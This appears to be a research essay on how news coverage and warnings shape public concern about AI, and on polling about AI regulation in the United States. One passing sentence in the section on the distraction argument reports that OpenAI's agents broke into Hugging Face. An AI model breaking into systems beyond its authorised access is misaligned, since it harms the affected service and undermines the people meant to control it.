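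Critics disagree about whether the media pay too much or too little attention to advanced AI. Some say that talk of superintelligent machines helps companies sell their products and distracts people from harms that are already happening. Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers, who urged journalists to hold powerful companies to account instead of marvelling at seemingly magical systems. They also cite interviews by Chubb and colleagues in which AI experts wanted more stories about "narrow" AI, systems built for particular tasks. People who expect dangerous systems soon complain that the news covers chatbots and homework while hardly anyone hears about a possible loss of control over AI.

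Catastrophe did not dominate written news about AI, at least until late 2024. In the 27-country study, 62% of AI articles mentioned no harm at all. Only a few of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues examined mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and the articles that used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Most of the articles (90%) focused mainly on the present. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* analyses 18,032 articles from 15 outlets and finds that descriptions of AI as thinking like a person are present but not dominant.

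Counts of articles can understate how much attention a warning gets. A front-page story about extinction may reach more readers than 50 short items about software, but all 51 count equally. Fears of losing control of AI aren't new. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz found that concern about loss of control grew over 30 years of New York Times coverage, as did hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

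Whether the media neglect catastrophe depends on how much coverage would be enough. One standard is what AI researchers worry about most. Existential risk was mentioned in 7% of articles about harm. By comparison, 3.4% of researchers named that risk to O'Donovan and colleagues, and at most 12% gave it or a related answer, so the news roughly matched the researchers' priorities. Another standard is how bad the outcome would be. Anyone who takes seriously the median estimate of 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey will find 3% of AI coverage very little.

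At the 2022–2024 rate, a person who read one AI article a week would see an existential risk mentioned about once every eight months, and a person who read three a day would see one about every 12 days. These are rough averages, since such stories come in bursts. The rate may also be too low, because the team's search terms, which included "virtual reality" and "weapons system" in the six-country study, probably picked up some articles with little connection to AI.

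There is a better case that the news media neglected how fast AI was improving. In the year before ChatGPT's release, more than half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample mentioned AI's shortcomings, and disappointment with AI was more common than hype. Some articles told readers to lower their expectations. Only five of the 208 mentioned a fear of mass job losses. ChatGPT's release then made AI one of the biggest stories in technology. Readers of these newspapers had little reason to expect such rapid progress, which may be part of why the public still expects slower progress than experts do. But many of the researchers whom reporters interviewed also expected slower progress at the time, and the reporters could hardly have been much better informed than them.

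### Has more coverage made people more concerned?

Public concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys in 2023 as news coverage surged, but in 2026 hardly anyone still told Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. Under agenda-setting theory, the added coverage should also have led more people to see AI as an important national problem.

Agenda-setting could still be happening if AI gets only a small share of all news. Coverage of AI can grow several times over and still be small compared with coverage of prices, wars and elections. Vicsek and colleagues describe the number of AI articles before ChatGPT as relatively low, and say only that AI may have made up a substantial share of the news since then. A fair test would compare AI's share of all coverage with its rank among voters' priorities.

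Even the rise in concern may not have come from news coverage. ChatGPT's release gave reporters a subject, but millions of people also tried the technology themselves and heard about it from friends, colleagues and their children's teachers. Coverage and concern would both have risen even if no article had influenced anyone. Editors may also have published more about AI because readers were already interested. Pew's series has only one large jump, in 2023, so almost anything else that increased that year would appear to explain it equally well.

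Differences between groups make it less likely that more news coverage of AI simply makes people more worried. Since 2023, concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64. The total amount of AI news can't explain these opposite trends, although the two groups may get different news. The difference between parties is even harder to explain. Right-wing outlets gave existential risk slightly more space than left-wing outlets did, yet in the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. The articles are older than the poll, and most Republicans don't get their news from the small sites in the sample. Still, if people simply absorbed the fears they read about, one would expect Republicans to be more worried.

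Weekly figures for news coverage and public concern could show which tends to rise first. But a dramatic event could still drive both, with coverage rising a few days before concern does in the polls. Interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording what they read and watch would show whether those who see more AI news become more worried than similar people who see less. Even then, people choose their own news, and those who are becoming anxious about AI may start to look for stories about it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a story.

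## Do news frames and warnings change what people think?

Warnings about AI change what people tell researchers, but only a little, and perhaps not for long. In one set of experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, without making them think it was less capable of causing everyday harm. In another, a pessimistic political statement about AI and jobs increased the share of people who wanted politicians to act by about seven percentage points, but the researchers could no longer detect a difference two months later.

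Most of this evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions.

### Headlines about extinction

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political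 slant.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes on three measures: how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be ("impact"). The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. The *p*-values are adjusted for the many comparisons in the study, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

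| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
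| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The clearest effect is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, the same as if one reader in four moved up a point and nobody else changed. This effect is on what people think AI could do, and someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without worrying about it.

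If warnings about extinction crowded out other concerns, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. But six of the seven estimates were increases, one of them significant. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Study 3's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and nobody repeated the test in Britain.

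People considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, as most polls would suggest, but surprisingly rated the impact of the two about equally. A ten-point scale may be too short for this comparison, since a person who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate the end of humanity only one point higher.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a common criticism of warnings about extinction, that they distract people from the risks AI poses now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, makes a more political version of the argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes her as saying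 that a few companies are gathering unprecedented economic and computing power in plain sight while science-fiction scenarios divert the public conversation.

El Louadi agrees with her and expects three consequences: governments will spend money and attention on systems that don't exist, the largest companies will pose as the only people who can keep AI safe, and the public will accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He wrote this in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of the dangers he called speculative are harder to dismiss now.

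Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
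2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so critics have to reject at least one of its premises. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it would have both attracted investors and alarmed safety researchers. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Many executives signed the extinction statement of May 2023, but so did academics, politicians and campaigners who don't share their interests.

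These replies show that the critics haven't proved their first premise, but it could still be true. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people who read about extinction care less about biased algorithms or misinformation, and found no consistent sign that they do. The first premise is about other effects, none of which concerns what an ordinary newspaper reader believes. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes describes the result more carefully than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

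Warnings about advanced AI could still distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals, who can become more concerned about several problems at once. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and holds four on the loss of human control, it can hold only six on hiring software, fraud and everything else, even if every member considers all of these problems serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with the "visibility gap" that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues see between speculative dangers and present harms. It leaves open whether institutions are distracted even though individuals are not. Survey ratings can't settle that question. Researchers would have to count hearings, research grants and enforcement staff before and after the warnings, and separate the effect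 of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

### Political statements about jobs

In the largest experiment on messages about jobs, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy what they believed and what they wanted politicians to do. The survey ran in October and early November 2024. Participants read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician, except for a control group, which read no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

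Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more closely than most people read the news. They then said whether politicians should intervene and why, and whether they would sign one of three petitions (one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced). In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved the answers.

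| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement changed people's reasons more than their demands, and it didn't make them significantly more willing to act. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilisation, but their conclusion holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. This evidence suggests that a politician who warned voters about AI would win some agreement but neither gain nor lose many signatures.

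The effects on support for particular policies were also weak. Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Perhaps thinking about AI and jobs for a few minutes leads people to select more policies, whatever they have read.

The statements mainly influenced people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic text lowered the demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic text made optimists more likely to mention job losses. Messages of this kind would bring opinions closer together. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues that points to the danger of opinions moving further apart. They found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divisions in North America,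 which politicians could easily exploit. The two findings are compatible because Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician to whom readers had no existing loyalty, whereas the same words from Donald Trump might have pushed readers apart.

People's policy views may be influenced more by a threat to their own work than by a speech about the economy. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

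People may also weigh lower prices against worries about jobs. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada, who judged scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed employment and prices. In every scenario, people were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. People, particularly Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) cites the study for the claim that support for rules depends on how they are framed, but the experiment tested reactions to AI's economic consequences, not to different descriptions of a law. The results suggest that a warning about lost jobs would persuade fewer people if they also heard that AI would make goods cheaper.

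Good news about AI can reduce support for regulating it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

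However, attitudes to AI and policy preferences don't always move together. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK to use generative AI. This group came to like the technology more and felt no more at risk from it, which suggests that using AI makes people more positive about it. YouGov's polls could show only a correlation. Yet the group also became more supportive of progressive social policy, seemingly because they were thinking about what AI would do to other people.

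### Which warnings people find most compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average.

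Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

One proposed explanation comes from terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world, so they ignore or reject a message about everyone dying. The results from Hoes and Gilardi fit this poorly, because their participants rated extinction as more plausible after reading about it. People could still accept such a warning and avoid thinking about it afterwards, which would explain why it doesn't move them to act.

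A message that ranks last of six may still be persuasive. The method measures which messages people prefer, and a respondent who finds all 18 persuasive must still call some of them the least compelling. It also doesn't show what anyone would do. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed in focus groups that people rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That matches the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a warning about jobs did not significantly increase willingness to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and ran their test to validate a strategy they already favoured. Their ranking is reasonable evidence that people find warnings about jobs and children more appealing than warnings about extinction, but weak evidence that those warnings would bring them into politics.

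### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning might change people's views more than five headlines do. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports audience members' answers to the same questions before and after the event.

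The median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose one answer category, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose less, from about 51% to 57%. Most people (54 of 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Nearly all agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but the share who strongly agreed grew from 73% to 85%.

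Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This would make sense if the talk was informative, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the case unconvincing.

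The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already called the risk a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 who answered the same question. Sceptics who did not attend might have reacted differently. Only about half of the audience, 89 people, answered both surveys, so the results may leave out those who left early or lost interest.

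The study also had no control group. According to the paper, an upward trend fits the 35 changed answers thousands of times better than an even chance of going up or down, which rules out luck but not other causes. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may want to be agreeable, even in an anonymous poll, and answering the same question twice can change an answer. Inviting people at random to this talk or to one on another subject would have dealt with both problems. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

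### How long the effects last and how much they matter

The Harvard survey measured opinions minutes after the event, and most message experiments do the same. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they supported. But the follow-up included only a quarter of the original sample, about 750 people per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about five points. Half of the original seven-point effect might therefore have remained. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about. Still, nothing suggests that one statement changed anyone's views permanently.

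Outside an experiment, people see many messages. This could make the effect of warnings larger, because someone who reads about rogue AI every week sees another warning before the effect of the last one wears off. It could also make the effect smaller, because the same person reads about AI designing new medicines. When messages compete, their effects may simply add up. The balanced statement raised the demand for intervention by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the effects of the pessimistic statement (+6.7) and the optimistic one (−2.6). If this holds generally, companies could cancel out much of a warning's effect by advertising the benefits of AI.

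Some opinions seem to hold up when people read arguments against them. The University of Maryland had 1,202 Americans read the strongest arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Afterwards, 74% favoured the treaty, with hardly any difference between the parties. No group answered before reading the arguments, so we can't tell whether the arguments changed people's opinions.

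The wording of a poll can affect people's answers more than a warning does. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, an advocacy group's survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. That 19-point spread is nearly three times the effect of the pessimistic statement about jobs, although the wordings may also have offered people different choices.

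Even a lasting change of opinion wouldn't necessarily make AI a priority. Hoes and Gilardi had people rate AI's dangers on a scale, and Battiston and colleagues asked about policies for AI and automation. Neither team reports whether more people then named AI as their country's most important problem.

Far fewer people signed a petition than said they would. Nearly 43% of all participants told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign one. At the end of the survey, the researchers gave them a link to the real petition on Change.org, and about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

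## Do people want AI regulated even when it has a cost?

Most Americans want more AI regulation, even when pollsters mention that it could slow progress or help China. Their support is not very specific, and they disagree about who should write the rules. Pollsters have hardly tested whether people would accept regulation that made them personally worse off.

### How many people want more regulation

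The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the most useful figures, because it asked a probability sample the same neutral question twice in 2026, which was whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March said "too little", 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little".

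The figure for independents is shaky. It comes from only 115 people, according to the May edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the August edition, the center grouped independents with people who hadn't named a party, and the spring figure for this larger group was 61%.

The center repeated the question in June and July, and 68% said "too little". The rise of 2.5 points is well within the margin of error. Of the 1,320 people in the second wave, 1,241 had also taken part in the first, and the change among them wasn't significant either. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect a large shift.

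A total can stay stable even when people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published the correlation between the same people's answers in the two waves for four of its other questions. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, so quite a few people had changed their answers within months. Opinions on regulation are probably no more stable.

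Other polls suggest similar levels of support. In May, Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary.

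Even some people who are optimistic about AI want more rules. In Annenberg's spring wave, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative one. But someone who wants labels on faked videos and someone who wants to ban more powerful systems would both answer "too little." The question also doesn't mention any drawback of regulation.

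### When rules compete with progress or China

Support for regulation would be weak if most people dropped it on hearing of a drawback, if a small change in wording could reverse it, or if people accepted only costs that fall on others. Pollsters have most often tested the effect of mentioning a drawback, usually slower progress or competition with China.

Most people support AI regulation even if it slows progress. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours regulation, found less support, with 57% of voters wanting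 more government oversight of AI companies even if progress slowed. "Maintaining" rules may sound more moderate than adding oversight, although the United States had few federal AI rules to maintain.

In the poll by Demand Progress, 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. That is 22 points more than the share who wanted government oversight even if it slowed progress. The prospect of slower progress probably explains part of the difference, but the phrase "government oversight" may also appeal to fewer people than the word "safe".

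The University of Maryland asked participants to consider the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Many were receptive to it, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic AI rules that the university tested.

Competition with China is a harder test of support for regulation, because a delay could let China get ahead. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage potential risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose the careful approach and 20% chose speed. But a careful approach needn't involve regulation, and voters weren't told that being careful would make the United States lose its lead.

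*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which the polling firm Change Research stated the cost more plainly. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead in AI, and more Republicans chose the rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated cost was that American companies would become less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

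People who don't have to choose between slowing AI down and developing it faster than China often want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. More people saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it.

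These wishes are compatible if the United States has a comfortable lead, but few Americans think it does. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% believe China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% believe the United States is, and 33% aren't sure. For those who think China is ahead, the United States can slow down and still overtake it only if China slows down even more. An international agreement could achieve that, but voters in the May Fox poll were split, with 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently.

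Many Americans care about leading the world in AI, but they care more about safety and jobs. In the same Pew survey, from June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an Associated Press and NORC poll conducted before the midterm elections. About 80% considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

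Ratings like these show the public's order of priorities, but not what people would give up. If 80% rate human control highly and 50% rate innovation highly, at least 30% rate both highly, and the poll can't show which of the two they would give up. The poll also found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, while only 8% think it is developing too slowly.

Whether younger or older people are more cautious about AI can depend on which drawback a pollster mentions. In Fox News's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose the careful approach over staying ahead of China. In May, Fox News asked whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation. Overall, 80% chose the public and 19% chose innovation, but only 66% of the youngest group chose protection, compared with 88% of the oldest. Falling behind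 China may seem a smaller loss to the young, since Pew found that only 26% of adults under 30 consider American leadership in AI highly important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute, which Axios describes as favouring a cautious approach to AI, ran one of the most detailed tests. Its June 2026 survey presented likely voters, drawn from opt-in panels, with pairs of policies. The table is based on the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording.

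| First option | Second option | First | Second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails: mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban on building more powerful systems until research proves them safe | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban on building more powerful systems until research proves them safe | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
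| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| More government review for serious risks | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Formal review before release | Companies test their own models, and the government acts mainly after problems | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Safety standards set by the government | Safety standards set by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

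In the first three choices, voters consistently preferred guardrails to the ban, and the ban to no regulation. Support for the ban was 63% when the only other option was no regulation, but 21% when voters could choose guardrails instead. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI. It doesn't claim that most Americans want to halt the development of more powerful AI, though someone could quote the 63% alone to support that claim.

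The wording probably increased support for guardrails. Voters read that guardrails would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control. The description of "no regulation" listed no benefits, such as faster innovation or cheaper products, and placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

The first three choices in the table contain no argument against regulation, although the AI Policy Institute says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". In the last three, voters first read that the government should help companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, that regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, or that companies understand the technology best. Between 62% and 69% still chose the stricter option. These results are better evidence of firm support than the 78%, although one of these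 questions also compared AI safety review to the review of new drugs, which most people already accept.

Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. If voters saw the questions in the published order, they had read about cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks before making any of these choices. Before choosing between guardrails and no regulation, they had also been asked whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. Eighty-four percent of them agreed. That question combines a claim about danger with a demand for action, so someone who accepts only one can't answer it accurately.

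The institute found that views on data centres also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to keep new data centres out of their community. This fell to 38% when the alternative included guardrails on AI and job protections such as retraining. Support for bans is evidently less firm than support for rules in general.

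The institute's poll used an opt-in panel and had an interested sponsor, so it is worth checking against another source. The Fox poll has neither problem, and 80% of its respondents favored protecting the public over innovation, which is at least as high as most of the institute's results. The sponsor and the sample therefore can't explain most of the support, though they may well have added several points to some of the figures.

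### How sponsors influence the results

A sponsor can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the topic, the alternatives, the questions that come first and the findings to publicise. The effects are visible on both sides of the debate.

The AI Policy Institute published a chart headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The chart leaves out several measures that fell below 65%. Among Republicans, 62% preferred required review to voluntary review, 61% preferred standards set by the government, and 49% supported working with other countries on shared standards. Most of the omitted results still favour oversight, but by less than the heading implies.

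Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for strict AI rules, presented other organisations' polls selectively. It wrote in its memo that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but it relied partly on the December Fox poll, in which 80% favoured developing AI carefully. It also quoted that poll's finding that only about one voter in ten wanted the president to regulate AI, and omitted that the most common choice of regulator was the technology industry, at 28%.

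Polls commissioned by the industry are usually about who should regulate AI rather than whether anyone should, which matches the industry's political aims. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI was preparing an advertising campaign for federal instead of state regulation. TechNet, an association of technology executives, commissioned a poll on the subject from the firm Morning Consult in November 2025. A month later, the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, hired the same firm for a poll. The results of the two polls, shown in the table with two later surveys, seem to contradict each other.

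| Survey | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | A single national AI development policy | 71% |
| | 50 states mandating their own development policies | 29% |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | States should be able to pass AI laws, to address local needs | 57% |
| | States should be prohibited from doing so, to spare companies a patchwork of regulations | 24% |
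| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The federal government should take the lead | 52% |
| | State governments should take the lead | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States may regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50% |
| | States may set their own rules | 20% |
| | States may not regulate AI | 16% |

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which offered no "not sure" option, found that about 70% of registered voters supported a single national policy. A month later, the same firm surveyed registered voters for Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and about 70% supported letting states make their own laws, excluding the 18% who chose "not sure".

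Both majorities are probably real. The questions differ in what happens to state laws if no national law exists. Voters could choose TechNet's national policy without prohibiting state laws, whereas the Tech Oversight Project explicitly asked about prohibiting them. The AI Policy Institute offered a compromise, and half of its respondents chose it. Many people apparently want one national law but don't want to stop the states from acting before Congress passes it.

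The wording also favoured each sponsor. Fifty states "mandating" fifty policies sounds chaotic, and few people object to "local needs". Before asking about state laws, the Tech Oversight Project asked voters about a White House dinner for technology executives and told them that President Trump had restricted state AI laws by executive order. That may have led his opponents to side with the states. Demand Progress (2025), which also opposes overriding state laws, used more leading wording. In a question about adding an override to a military funding bill, it told voters that Democrats considered such provisions "unrelated and unpopular".

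TechNet asked voters about a national policy twice in the same interview. In between, they answered about a dozen questions that mostly argued against separate state laws, including that these would burden start-ups and help China. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet (2025) reported the higher figure in its announcement. The rise is small given how many one-sided arguments voters heard, which suggests that a few minutes of persuasion doesn't easily change people's preferences on this issue.

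TechNet's summary also changed the meaning of one result. In the survey, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the necessary knowledge and should not set "national security standards" for AI. The summary says that most Americans don't want these authorities to set "security standards". Omitting "national" makes the finding seem to cover ordinary consumer protection as well as defence.

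TechNet didn't ask whether the country needs more AI rules or fewer, so its poll doesn't challenge the finding that most people want more. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, comes closer to challenging it. Its report *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* concludes from a survey of 1,170 likely voters that people reject broad restrictions that could stifle American leadership, but it also says they want accountability for the misuse of AI.

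Some organisations with very different politics oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group, ran three surveys about it in 2025 and reports strong opposition among both parties' voters. The institute itself opposes the ban, so its surveys aren't a neutral check, but they show that the result doesn't depend on a left-wing sponsor.

### Where support could still give way

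People who want AI regulated don't agree on who should do it. In December, Fox News found voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). In Annenberg's spring wave, a third weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Distrust of both the industry and the federal government makes the choice harder. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said industry-drafted regulations are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% said they are meant mainly to protect the public. In an earlier Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

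An opponent of a particular bill could exploit this distrust without arguing against regulation in general. The AI Policy Institute's lowest result for federal oversight was still a majority, 59%, on a question that included critics' warnings that safety testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. A real campaign would repeat those warnings for months, which could reduce support further.

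Party loyalty could also weaken support. In spring, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to tell the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. When the center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg tested, but it still shows how much more divided people are when a question involves politicians they feel strongly about. Many Republicans nevertheless seem to disagree with Trump about the pace of AI. About half of them said in the AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, although he has publicly opposed slowing it down.

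Personal costs are the least tested kind. In *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Rowland reports that David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, thinks so many people support regulating AI because it costs people with ordinary jobs nothing. Slower innovation and a Chinese lead are losses to companies or the country, and a voter may not expect to notice either.

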